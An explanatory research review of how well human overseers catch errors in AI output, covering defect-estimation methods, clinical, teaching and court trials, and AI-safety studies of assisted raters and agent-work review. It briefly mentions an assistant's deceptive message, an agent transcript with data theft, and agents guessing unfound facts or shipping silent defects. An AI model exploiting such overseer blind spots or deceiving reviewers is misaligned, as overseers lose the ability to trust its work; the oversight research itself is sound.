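Suppose two checkers each read all 10,000 outputs and catch 60% of the defects. Each finds about 30, and 18 of those are shared, so the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 18 = 50. Together they have found 42, which leaves 8 undetected. The overlap also gives the second checker's catch rate, since that checker found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. The method needs ground truth only to confirm that the finds are real.

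This estimate is weak because it assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose half of 50 defects are easy, with a 90% catch rate, and half are hard, with a 30% catch rate. Each checker still finds 30, but 22 or 23 of those are now found by both, so the estimated total drops to 40 and the apparent catch rate rises from 60% to 75%. Both errors make the work look better than it is.

According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection missed. Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested it in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, using requirements documents with known defects that professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the models was accurate enough with fewer than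 four inspectors. The method also needs checkers to find many of the same defects. In a spot check of 1,000 outputs with 5 defects, the two checkers would both find about two of them, and one more or fewer would change the estimate greatly.

Two AI models are a poor choice of checkers for this purpose, even though they cost little to use. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. A large overlap between two such checkers may show only that they miss the same defects.

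### Clusters, rare disasters and blind spots

Defects often come in clusters, as when a bad template spoils every message in a thread. Clustering does no harm if the checker draws single outputs at random from the whole week, but people often sample whole conversations or case files because these are easier to read. Suppose that 200 checked outputs come from 20 conversations of 10 messages each, and that defects within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The usual adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 200 checks give about as much information as 36 independent ones. If a perfect checker finds no defects, the rule of three then puts the upper limit on the defect rate at about 8% instead of 1.5%.

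In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of planted defects in AI code review, counting repeated trials on the same cases as separate evidence gave a p-value of 0.017. When the analysis treated each case as a single unit, the p-value rose to 0.0625, which is not significant by the usual standard. For a separate error rate, which was zero, the paper calculates a rule-of-three limit of about 2.1% but does not present it as a real upper bound, because the claims it counted were also grouped within cases.

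Random sampling is unlikely to find rare severe defects. If one output a week in the example could seriously hurt someone, 200 checks by the 60% checker have a 1.2% chance of finding it. A 95% chance of finding at least one such defect would take about 50,000 checks, equal to five weeks' entire output. An organisation worried about wrong doses would do better to check every output that mentions a dose and use the random sample to estimate the ordinary defect rate.

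Some defects escape no matter how many people look. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had AI models read short programs, some of which contained defects that had already survived the visible tests. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings would have caught about 60% if they had missed defects independently, but they caught 30%. Pooling twenty readings from three families of models raised this to 48%, but also flagged 36% of the correct programs. Agreement among checkers does not rule out a shared error, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect.

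A human spot checker who has only the finished text will also miss omissions that leave no trace in it. Suppose that 20 of the 50 defective outputs have such omissions, and that the organisation measured its checker's 60% catch rate on visible errors. The corrected estimate will settle at 30 defects a week, and more checks will narrow the confidence interval around 30. To count the other 20, the checker also needs the recording or the case file.

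## Experiments with doctors, nurses, teachers and court staff

A spot check can estimate how many defects get past an overseer, but not how many the overseer had a chance to catch. Experimenters can measure both because they choose cases whose right answers they already know. They typically ask professionals to judge a set of cases, give some or all of the professionals AI help, and make some of that help wrong on purpose.

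### What each comparison can show

Without scores from people working unaided, an experiment shows how strongly advice sways people but not whether it leaves them better or worse off. With those scores, one can calculate the average effect of an AI system whose advice is wrong in a share q of cases:

average effect = (1 − q) × gain from right advice − q × loss from wrong advice

If right advice raises people's accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30, an AI system that errs in 10% of cases raises accuracy by 6 points on average, and one that errs in half of cases lowers it by 10. Experimenters who plant errors choose the error rate, so their average results depend on that choice as well as on the people and the AI system. Separate results for right and wrong advice are usually more informative than the average.

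### Doctors who received faulty help

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed any given error, and only one corrected all four.

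Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

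The catch rate is a rough estimate because it comes from 20 physicians and four errors. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the simulation can't show whether they would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had been writing from scratch.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians then scored the answers, without knowing who had received which advice, on the range of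 diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

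These averages include the three cases in which the experimenters inserted no errors. If the whole loss came from the other three, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the other participants, the loss among those who consulted it was about 40 points.

No group in this trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with a similar format, also in Pakistan. The 58 physicians who completed it scored 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. By comparison, 73.3% with advice that is wrong half the time doesn't look disastrous. But the two trials had different participants and may have used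 cases of different difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could use it, which suggests that they passed up a lot of correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with a larger gap, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The same doctors can follow too much wrong advice and too little correct advice, which an average score won't show.

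An older mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used the same design. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, and experience only partly protected the radiologists from these errors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Only one group received a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting them. This group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than the group without it, with a confidence interval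 from 1.4 to 13.9.

A traffic light of this kind also gives physicians information, so they may have become more careful, or they may have learned from three additional AI models which answers to distrust. The design can't separate the two. The planted errors probably make the lights look better than they would in a clinic, because the experimenters wrote them and the three models had no particular reason to share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models often make the same natural errors, and the light could stay green when they do.

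### Nurses and predictions of varying quality

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) uses Joint Activity Testing, a method that measures people's performance with and without AI on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. The researchers describe their test of the method in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the test, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI or with AI that provided a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or both.

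Participants were scored on how much more concerned they were about patients who turned out to be emergencies than about the others. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A loss can exceed 100% because the score is a difference between two ratings. Suppose that, without AI, nurses give emergencies an average rating of 8 and other patients 4, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points, while a 110% loss turns it into −0.4, meaning the nurses are slightly more concerned about the patients who are not emergencies.

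Using the midpoint of each range, the average effect is zero when about 36% of the predictions are of the most misleading kind and the rest are of the most accurate kind. An AI system that misleads less often than that would raise average performance but could still seriously harm the patients it misjudges, which is why Morey and colleagues want results for each level of AI performance and not just one average.

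The misleading predictions hurt nurses' performance most on cases that the nurses found easy on their own. Tested separately, the nurses and the algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths, because the algorithm struggled where the nurses did well. Shi and colleagues would call this a large opportunity, but their term assumes that people's answers stay the same when they see the AI's, and the nurses' answers changed. Adding notes on vital signs to a prediction, which might have helped nurses to check it, made no significant difference.

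Nearly all the participants were students, and rating concern is quite different from deciding what to do at a bedside. Unlike the physicians' trials with planted errors, the experiment also measured performance without AI, so the losses it found are relative to that baseline.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked whether people treat the same mistake differently when they think a machine made it. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work each, with a list stating which of its five answers were correct. Each teacher also saw a suggested score of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI system, and then gave a grade. The fair score was 8 in half of the scenarios, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the rest, where only one was.

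The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.386 points if it was attributed to a colleague and 1.586 if it was attributed to an AI system. The regression estimate of the difference is 0.302 points, or 22% of the colleague average, while the raw averages differ by 14%. When the suggestion was too generous, the attribution made no statistically detectable difference.

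So the AI label mattered, but most of the remaining error also occurred when the suggestion was attributed to a colleague. On average, the teachers' grades were about half as far from the fair score as the suggestion was, although the list of correct answers made the fair score easy to work out. Some teachers may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five must earn an 8. A group that saw no suggested score would have shown how much of the gap came from this disagreement.

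Goulas and colleagues attribute the result to perceived competence, arguing that teachers defer to a strict AI system because it seems rigorous. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the source only after choosing a grade, so some may have rated it to fit their choice. In both scenarios they also rated the AI system lower on average than the colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust did not make the teachers more vigilant.

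Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were least likely to correct a harsh AI grade. An organisation that picks its most technically confident staff to oversee AI may therefore be choosing badly, though the study covered only one grading task in one country, and the incentive was a €0.50 charitable donation.

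### Court files with cited evidence

Assistance can also improve review considerably. The best evidence for this comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Each year, the Superior Court of Los Angeles sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

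The researchers built an assistant that finds relevant passages in a case file, confirms that each quotation appears there, and then recommends a finding on whether the case satisfies a requirement. The reviewer sees the recommendation with the quotations and can open the original page. In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students had the assistant. The researchers didn't plant errors, so any mistakes students saw from the assistant were ones it made on its own.

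Students with the assistant were right about the requirements 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 25.9% less time on each. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for unassisted students, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant. The difference between the last two is too small to be statistically reliable, but it shows that the students did not simply copy the recommendations.

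The students' rates improved, though accuracy can rise while the catch rate falls, as in the earlier example of the hypothetical reviewer. The table covers 204 case reviews in each group.

| Type of defect | Reviews with the defect | Catch rate without / with assistant | False alarm rate without / with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73% / 82% | 18% / 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% / 94% | 7% / 9% |
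| Requires an amended complaint | 44 | 86% / 89% | 31% / 18% |

For defects that require an amended complaint, the rates imply that d′ rose from about 1.6 to 2.1, so the students became better at telling defective cases from sound ones. The 9-point gain in the top row amounts to one extra case, so the evidence for it is thin. For defects that should reduce the amount, students who used the assistant missed one of 18, compared with seven for the unassisted group.

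The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted a few that unassisted students had avoided. Citations probably helped, because checking a quoted payment date takes much less time than finding it in 55 pages. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching documents for specific facts. Doctors reviewing drafted patient messages often have no source passage to check. In the ketoacidosis case, for example, the doctor had to recognise a pattern in the symptoms.

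Three research assistants determined the right answers in this study by majority vote, and individual assistants disagreed on up to 12% of decisions for some requirements. The participants were also new to the work and used the tool for at most one afternoon or evening session. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court because reliance on the tool may change with longer use.

### Following patients after the review

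Unlike these experiments, the Swedish mammography trial tracked what happened after the work was finished, in 105,934 women. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The system also supported the radiologists' decisions, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without the system.

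The trial counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening round and the next. They are the closest thing in screening to defects that escaped, although some tumours grow after the examination and no reader could have seen them. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results per 1,000 women:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
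| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers caught, here 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. Specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. The AI-supported process also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Interval cancers fell by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore supports the claim that the new process doesn't miss meaningfully more cancers than the old one, but doesn't establish that it misses fewer. Sensitivity rose significantly, but it would also rise if screening found tumours that would never have caused trouble, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers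 were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial tested a whole process, so its results don't show how often radiologists overruled the AI system when it was wrong. In Norwegian data, the version used in Sweden gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found. Under the Swedish process, a single reader would have examined each of the remaining 12.9%. A hospital can decide whether to adopt the process without knowing what share of these cancers that reader would catch. It would need that figure if the AI system deteriorated, because the trial's results describe one version of the software working normally.

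### Predicting the effect of assistance from less data

Large trials are slow, and an organisation may have many designs to choose from. It could show people the AI's exact confidence, a traffic-light signal or nothing, and it could let the AI decide some cases alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a way to use a single experiment to predict how all these designs would perform.

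Their method suits questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability x that the statement is true, and x must be calibrated, so that 90% of the statements with x = 0.9 are true. The experimenters show people x and record how often they answer correctly, which gives a function V(x). The economists call V(x) a sufficient statistic because the designer needs to know nothing else about how people think. An AI deciding alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). It should decide alone wherever this is higher than V(x), and people should decide the rest.

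Suppose people are right 92% of the time when x is 0.95 and 75% of the time when it is 0.60. The AI alone would be right 95% and 60% of the time, so it should decide the confident cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. If the two kinds of case are equally common, overall accuracy is 85%. If a better model is confident in 80% of cases, accuracy rises to 91%, which can be calculated without another experiment with people.

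The same function predicts the effect of a vaguer signal. If a yellow light covers equal numbers of cases with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, people should respond as they would to 0.5. In the experiment V was convex, so on average people did at least as well when shown the separate probabilities as when shown one signal for both. Showing the exact probability was therefore the best policy for cases that people decide, though a three-level signal did about as well.

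Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from an online fact-checking task and then tested five designs. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best design let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases, where showing them the AI's estimate added almost nothing. People gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had earlier found that radiologists also underweight AI predictions and, on average, gain nothing from them.

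The method assumes that V stays the same when the design changes. If people stop checking because the AI is nearly always right, V changes and the prediction fails. The test of five designs is good evidence against a large change in V, but its participants were members of the public doing an online task. Professionals who use a tool for months could behave differently.

V measures accuracy, so a missed defect and a false alarm lower it equally. The rule can therefore remove a reviewer who lowers the escape rate, if that reviewer also rejects enough correct answers. The method allows for objectives other than accuracy, and an organisation that is more concerned about missed defects than false alarms should use one.

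### Do the experiments contain too many errors?

Most of this evidence is open to the objection that no hospital would keep an AI system that was wrong half the time. The experiments differ widely in how often the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of AI advice that was wrong | Unaided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, patient messages | 20 | 22% | No |
| Qazi and colleagues, planted errors | 44 | 50% in one group | No |
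| Qazi and colleagues, nudge | 72 | 50% | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 27 | 30% | No |
| Goulas and colleagues, grades | 1,339 | 100%, one grade each | No |
| Worledge and colleagues, court files | 66 | About 7%, none planted | Yes |

The objection is right about average harm. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice in half the cases lowered the overall score by 14 points. If each wrong recommendation did the same damage in a clinic where 5% were wrong, the overall loss would be 1.4 points. Quoting 14 points as the harm from using ChatGPT in that clinic would overstate it about tenfold, before counting any benefit from the right advice.

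The experiments probably overstate catch rates, though, because people who keep meeting errors have a reason to stay alert, and rare errors are generally harder to detect. Biro and colleagues suspected that even in their simulation, the 14 sound drafts had lowered the doctors' vigilance. If so, doctors who see one serious error in a hundred drafts would catch fewer than one in three of those errors. The teachers' results are less prone to this problem because each teacher saw only one suggested score and could not learn from a run of bad ones. Frequent errors may also make people doubt correct advice, in which case the experiments understate how much a reliable AI system helps.

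Other features of an experiment can matter as much as the number of errors. In the Los Angeles audit, Worledge and colleagues examined 92 cases drawn from requests for default judgment and found six with defects that should have prevented the judgment. The court had rejected none of them. The unassisted law students caught 73% of such defects, which were about as common in the cases they reviewed as in the audit. The students had ten minutes instead of four, an explicit checklist and the knowledge that they were being tested. Six cases are few, but a gap that large suggests that experiments can overstate how well overseers catch errors in practice, even when the share of errors is realistic.

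Written cases can also underestimate how well overseers perform. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on AI and diagnosis comes from fixed texts or structured tasks. A doctor reading an invented case can't draw on years of knowing the patient, as the clinician who corrected the norovirus reply may have done. In practice, doctors could therefore catch a larger share of the errors that such knowledge would expose than they do in experiments.

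Comparing the studies doesn't show how strong these biases are. The law students received the smallest share of wrong advice and caught most of it, while Biro's doctors received three times that share and missed two-thirds of it. But the students could open the page that a recommendation cited, and that difference could easily outweigh any effect of the error rate. To isolate that effect, a study would have to give the same overseers the same task with errors at several different rates.

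## Experiments on checking model answers and the work of AI agents

AI safety researchers run similar experiments on more general tasks, such as deciding whether an AI assistant lied or whether a household robot should refuse an order. They mostly recruit members of the public online, so they can collect far more judgements than a trial with doctors can. In the largest of these studies, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

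### Two kinds of help

Some raters worked unassisted, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale, before choosing their own. The interface shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to keep raters from defaulting to the first or most confident suggestion.

The remaining raters worked with Gemini 3 Flash, which split each question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the others blank. It then either split the unresolved questions further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

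| Committee accuracy | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers: all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers: items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions: all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Smaller questions: items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the share of the model's errors that people corrected fell by two-fifths or more. Sonnet alone got about 1,370 items wrong. Unassisted committees got about 500 of those right, and committees that saw candidate answers got about 280 right. The committees that saw candidate answers made up most of this loss on the items Sonnet got right, where they gave about 190 more correct answers than the unassisted committees.

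Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational and don't establish what the assistance caused. They ran the conditions as separate studies during July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning raters at random. Some groups were also small. On the robot tasks, committees recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions, but the unassisted group had only 11 people.

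The reference answers are another weakness, because the researchers allowed up to 10% of a dataset's labels to be wrong. If the model is right and the label is wrong, the item counts as a model error, and a rater whom the model correctly persuades is counted as missing that error. In one case that looked like over-reliance, the raters had agreed with the model that an agent's behaviour was suspicious, and the transcript did contain the data theft that the model described. Label errors could explain part of the fall in corrections, but probably not the whole fall of about 15 points seen with both methods.

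The effects also varied widely between datasets. On questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. On factual questions that call for a web search, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant had no search tool for these questions, so raters were reading suggestions made from memory. On a test of whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 6.2 points.

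Raters rarely chose the right answer when it was listed but Sonnet's top candidate was wrong. In those cases, among raters who picked a listed candidate, only 11% chose the right one on the deception test, and 16% did on a test of which reply a user preferred. In one conversation, an assistant answered a question about eating disorders in a way that presumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive, which matched the label. Two of the three assisted raters did not, although the correct answer was among the candidates. The rationale for the correct answer began with "one could argue", while the rationale for the wrong answer was worded firmly. Hiding the model's confidence may have little effect when the wording of its rationales reveals it.

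On cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. People were mostly given finished answers to approve, although the method was supposed to give them the uncertain parts of a task.

Two mistakes in handling the data nearly changed the results. In one dataset, ratings from before the study had enlarged the unassisted committees to about seven people, and larger committees vote more accurately. In another, the software discarded 25.8% of unassisted ratings because of their format. It discarded only 0.08% from the group with smaller questions, because that group's interface limited what they could type. This error alone had produced most of the method's apparent advantage on that dataset. Anyone comparing overseers with and without a tool could make the same mistakes.

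### Evidence without a verdict

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had tried earlier versions of both methods with GPT-5-mini. They gave help only on the questions where the model was least confident, and reported results for 122 of them. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

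Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the results only partly support that. People did no worse with help when the model was wrong. Their gain on those questions was smaller, but it accounts for about a third of the overall improvement because the model was wrong on 62% of the questions. Their accuracy also had less room to fall than that of the raters in the later study, because without help they were right on about 19% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 37% for the later committees.

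Splitting questions up worked worse, at 26.3% accuracy, and got all 17 questions about deception wrong. GPT-5-mini had split up the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of its sub-questions covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. To prevent this, the later version of the method begins with the overall objective.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a form of help that avoided over-reliance, at least for a while. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and a tenth group worked unassisted. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

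Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the reasoning or the verdict, was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy on these sentences. When the hidden verdict was right, these raters scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% unassisted. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference too small to be reliable. Raters who saw everything, including the reasoning and verdict, scored higher still when the verdict was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly lower than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing two full arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt accuracy.

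The law students in the Los Angeles court experiment did well despite seeing a recommendation, but they could settle many questions by opening a page in the case file. Even an accurate web quotation may not settle a claim, so a verdict on a difficult sentence could sway the reader more.

When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing them the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, now lowered accuracy. An organisation that tests a review tool on new staff could therefore choose one that makes them less accurate once they have more practice.

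### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Agarwal and colleagues got their best results by using the AI's answers when it was confident and giving people the remaining cases. The same approach worked in the fact-checking study. The AI fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of sentences. Sending the low-confidence ones to groups of unassisted raters raised this to 89.3%, and giving the raters evidence raised it to 91.3%.

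The broader studies had little success with this approach. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, far too little for their sample to distinguish from chance. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, and the best-performing rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model, while a perfect rule would have gained more than ten points.

The rules failed because the model's confidence poorly predicted its errors. On the deception questions used by Xu and colleagues, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the safety and deception tasks in the later study, three different rules all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that people could have supplied. People can't correct confident errors they are never shown, however high their catch rate is on the cases they do see.

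### Does the overseer beat simply deferring?

An overseer who accepts every answer is as accurate as the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could be more accurate than the model by questioning it. They gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model, an old version of GPT-3.5, was right most of the time but not always. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was wrong on exactly one of the four.

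Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by deferring to the model on every question, and the difference is statistically significant. Some participants knew they could earn a bonus for good questioning strategies, but this had no detectable effect.

On the one question in four that the model had got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat, so participants only had to agree with it. In another 12, participants succeeded for reasons such as an apparent slip, prior knowledge or luck. Only the remaining 40 drew out contradictions or combined what they learned from different questions. Those 40 are 21% of all participants, which is a better estimate than 37.5% of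 how often questioning exposed an error.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The result is also hard to reconcile with the fact-checking study, where opposing arguments made no difference. Participants who read the arguments were worse at judging how likely their final answers were to be right, so reading them may have made participants doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones.

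In a second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. One group also received a research guide that GPT-4 had written. Afterwards, both groups were more confident in the answers, even wrong ones, and the guide brought no overall advantage. These people knew the model's answer before they searched, whereas the successful raters in the fact-checking study saw evidence without a verdict. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, would explain the difference. But this experiment measured confidence while the fact-checking study measured accuracy, and no experiment has compared the two arrangements directly.

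Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the experiment's factual questions, participants who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. A simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's could explain much of the success. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it doesn't require the ability to spot a faulty argument.

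### Checking what an agent did

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, filling in forms or editing files, and the overseer usually sees the result with a log of the steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, and those in the first two were employees of a large technology company.

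In the first study, participants ran three set tasks at once and could step in at any time. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza was wrong, as were five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to work out the saving from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

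Participants also changed their minds about what counted as an error. One asked for every tuna appetiser recipe on a website, received five of the six and decided that five was probably enough. A study with fixed answers would count this as a missed defect.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text justified the answer and linked to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand.

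| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it can show a sensible sequence of steps while hiding that one of them went wrong. But each percentage for wrong results is based on only 23 judgements, and each summary was used with a different set of tasks, so the specification's tasks may have had errors that were easier to spot.

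For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance with 12 people. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent's answer. Judging the interface by review times and staff confidence would therefore make it look more successful than the accuracy results support.

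### Where a check breaks down

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what people did between receiving faulty work and approving it. In their main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had silent defects that those tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

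Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. To see where the other attempts went wrong, the researchers combined logs of participants' actions with their messages to the agent and the tests they ran.

One task was to add up gym members' approved charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the defect, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. The participant would still have to notice the wrong total and then correct the code.

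| Stage reached | Both rounds (71 tasks) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the automatic tests | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code, without a targeted test.

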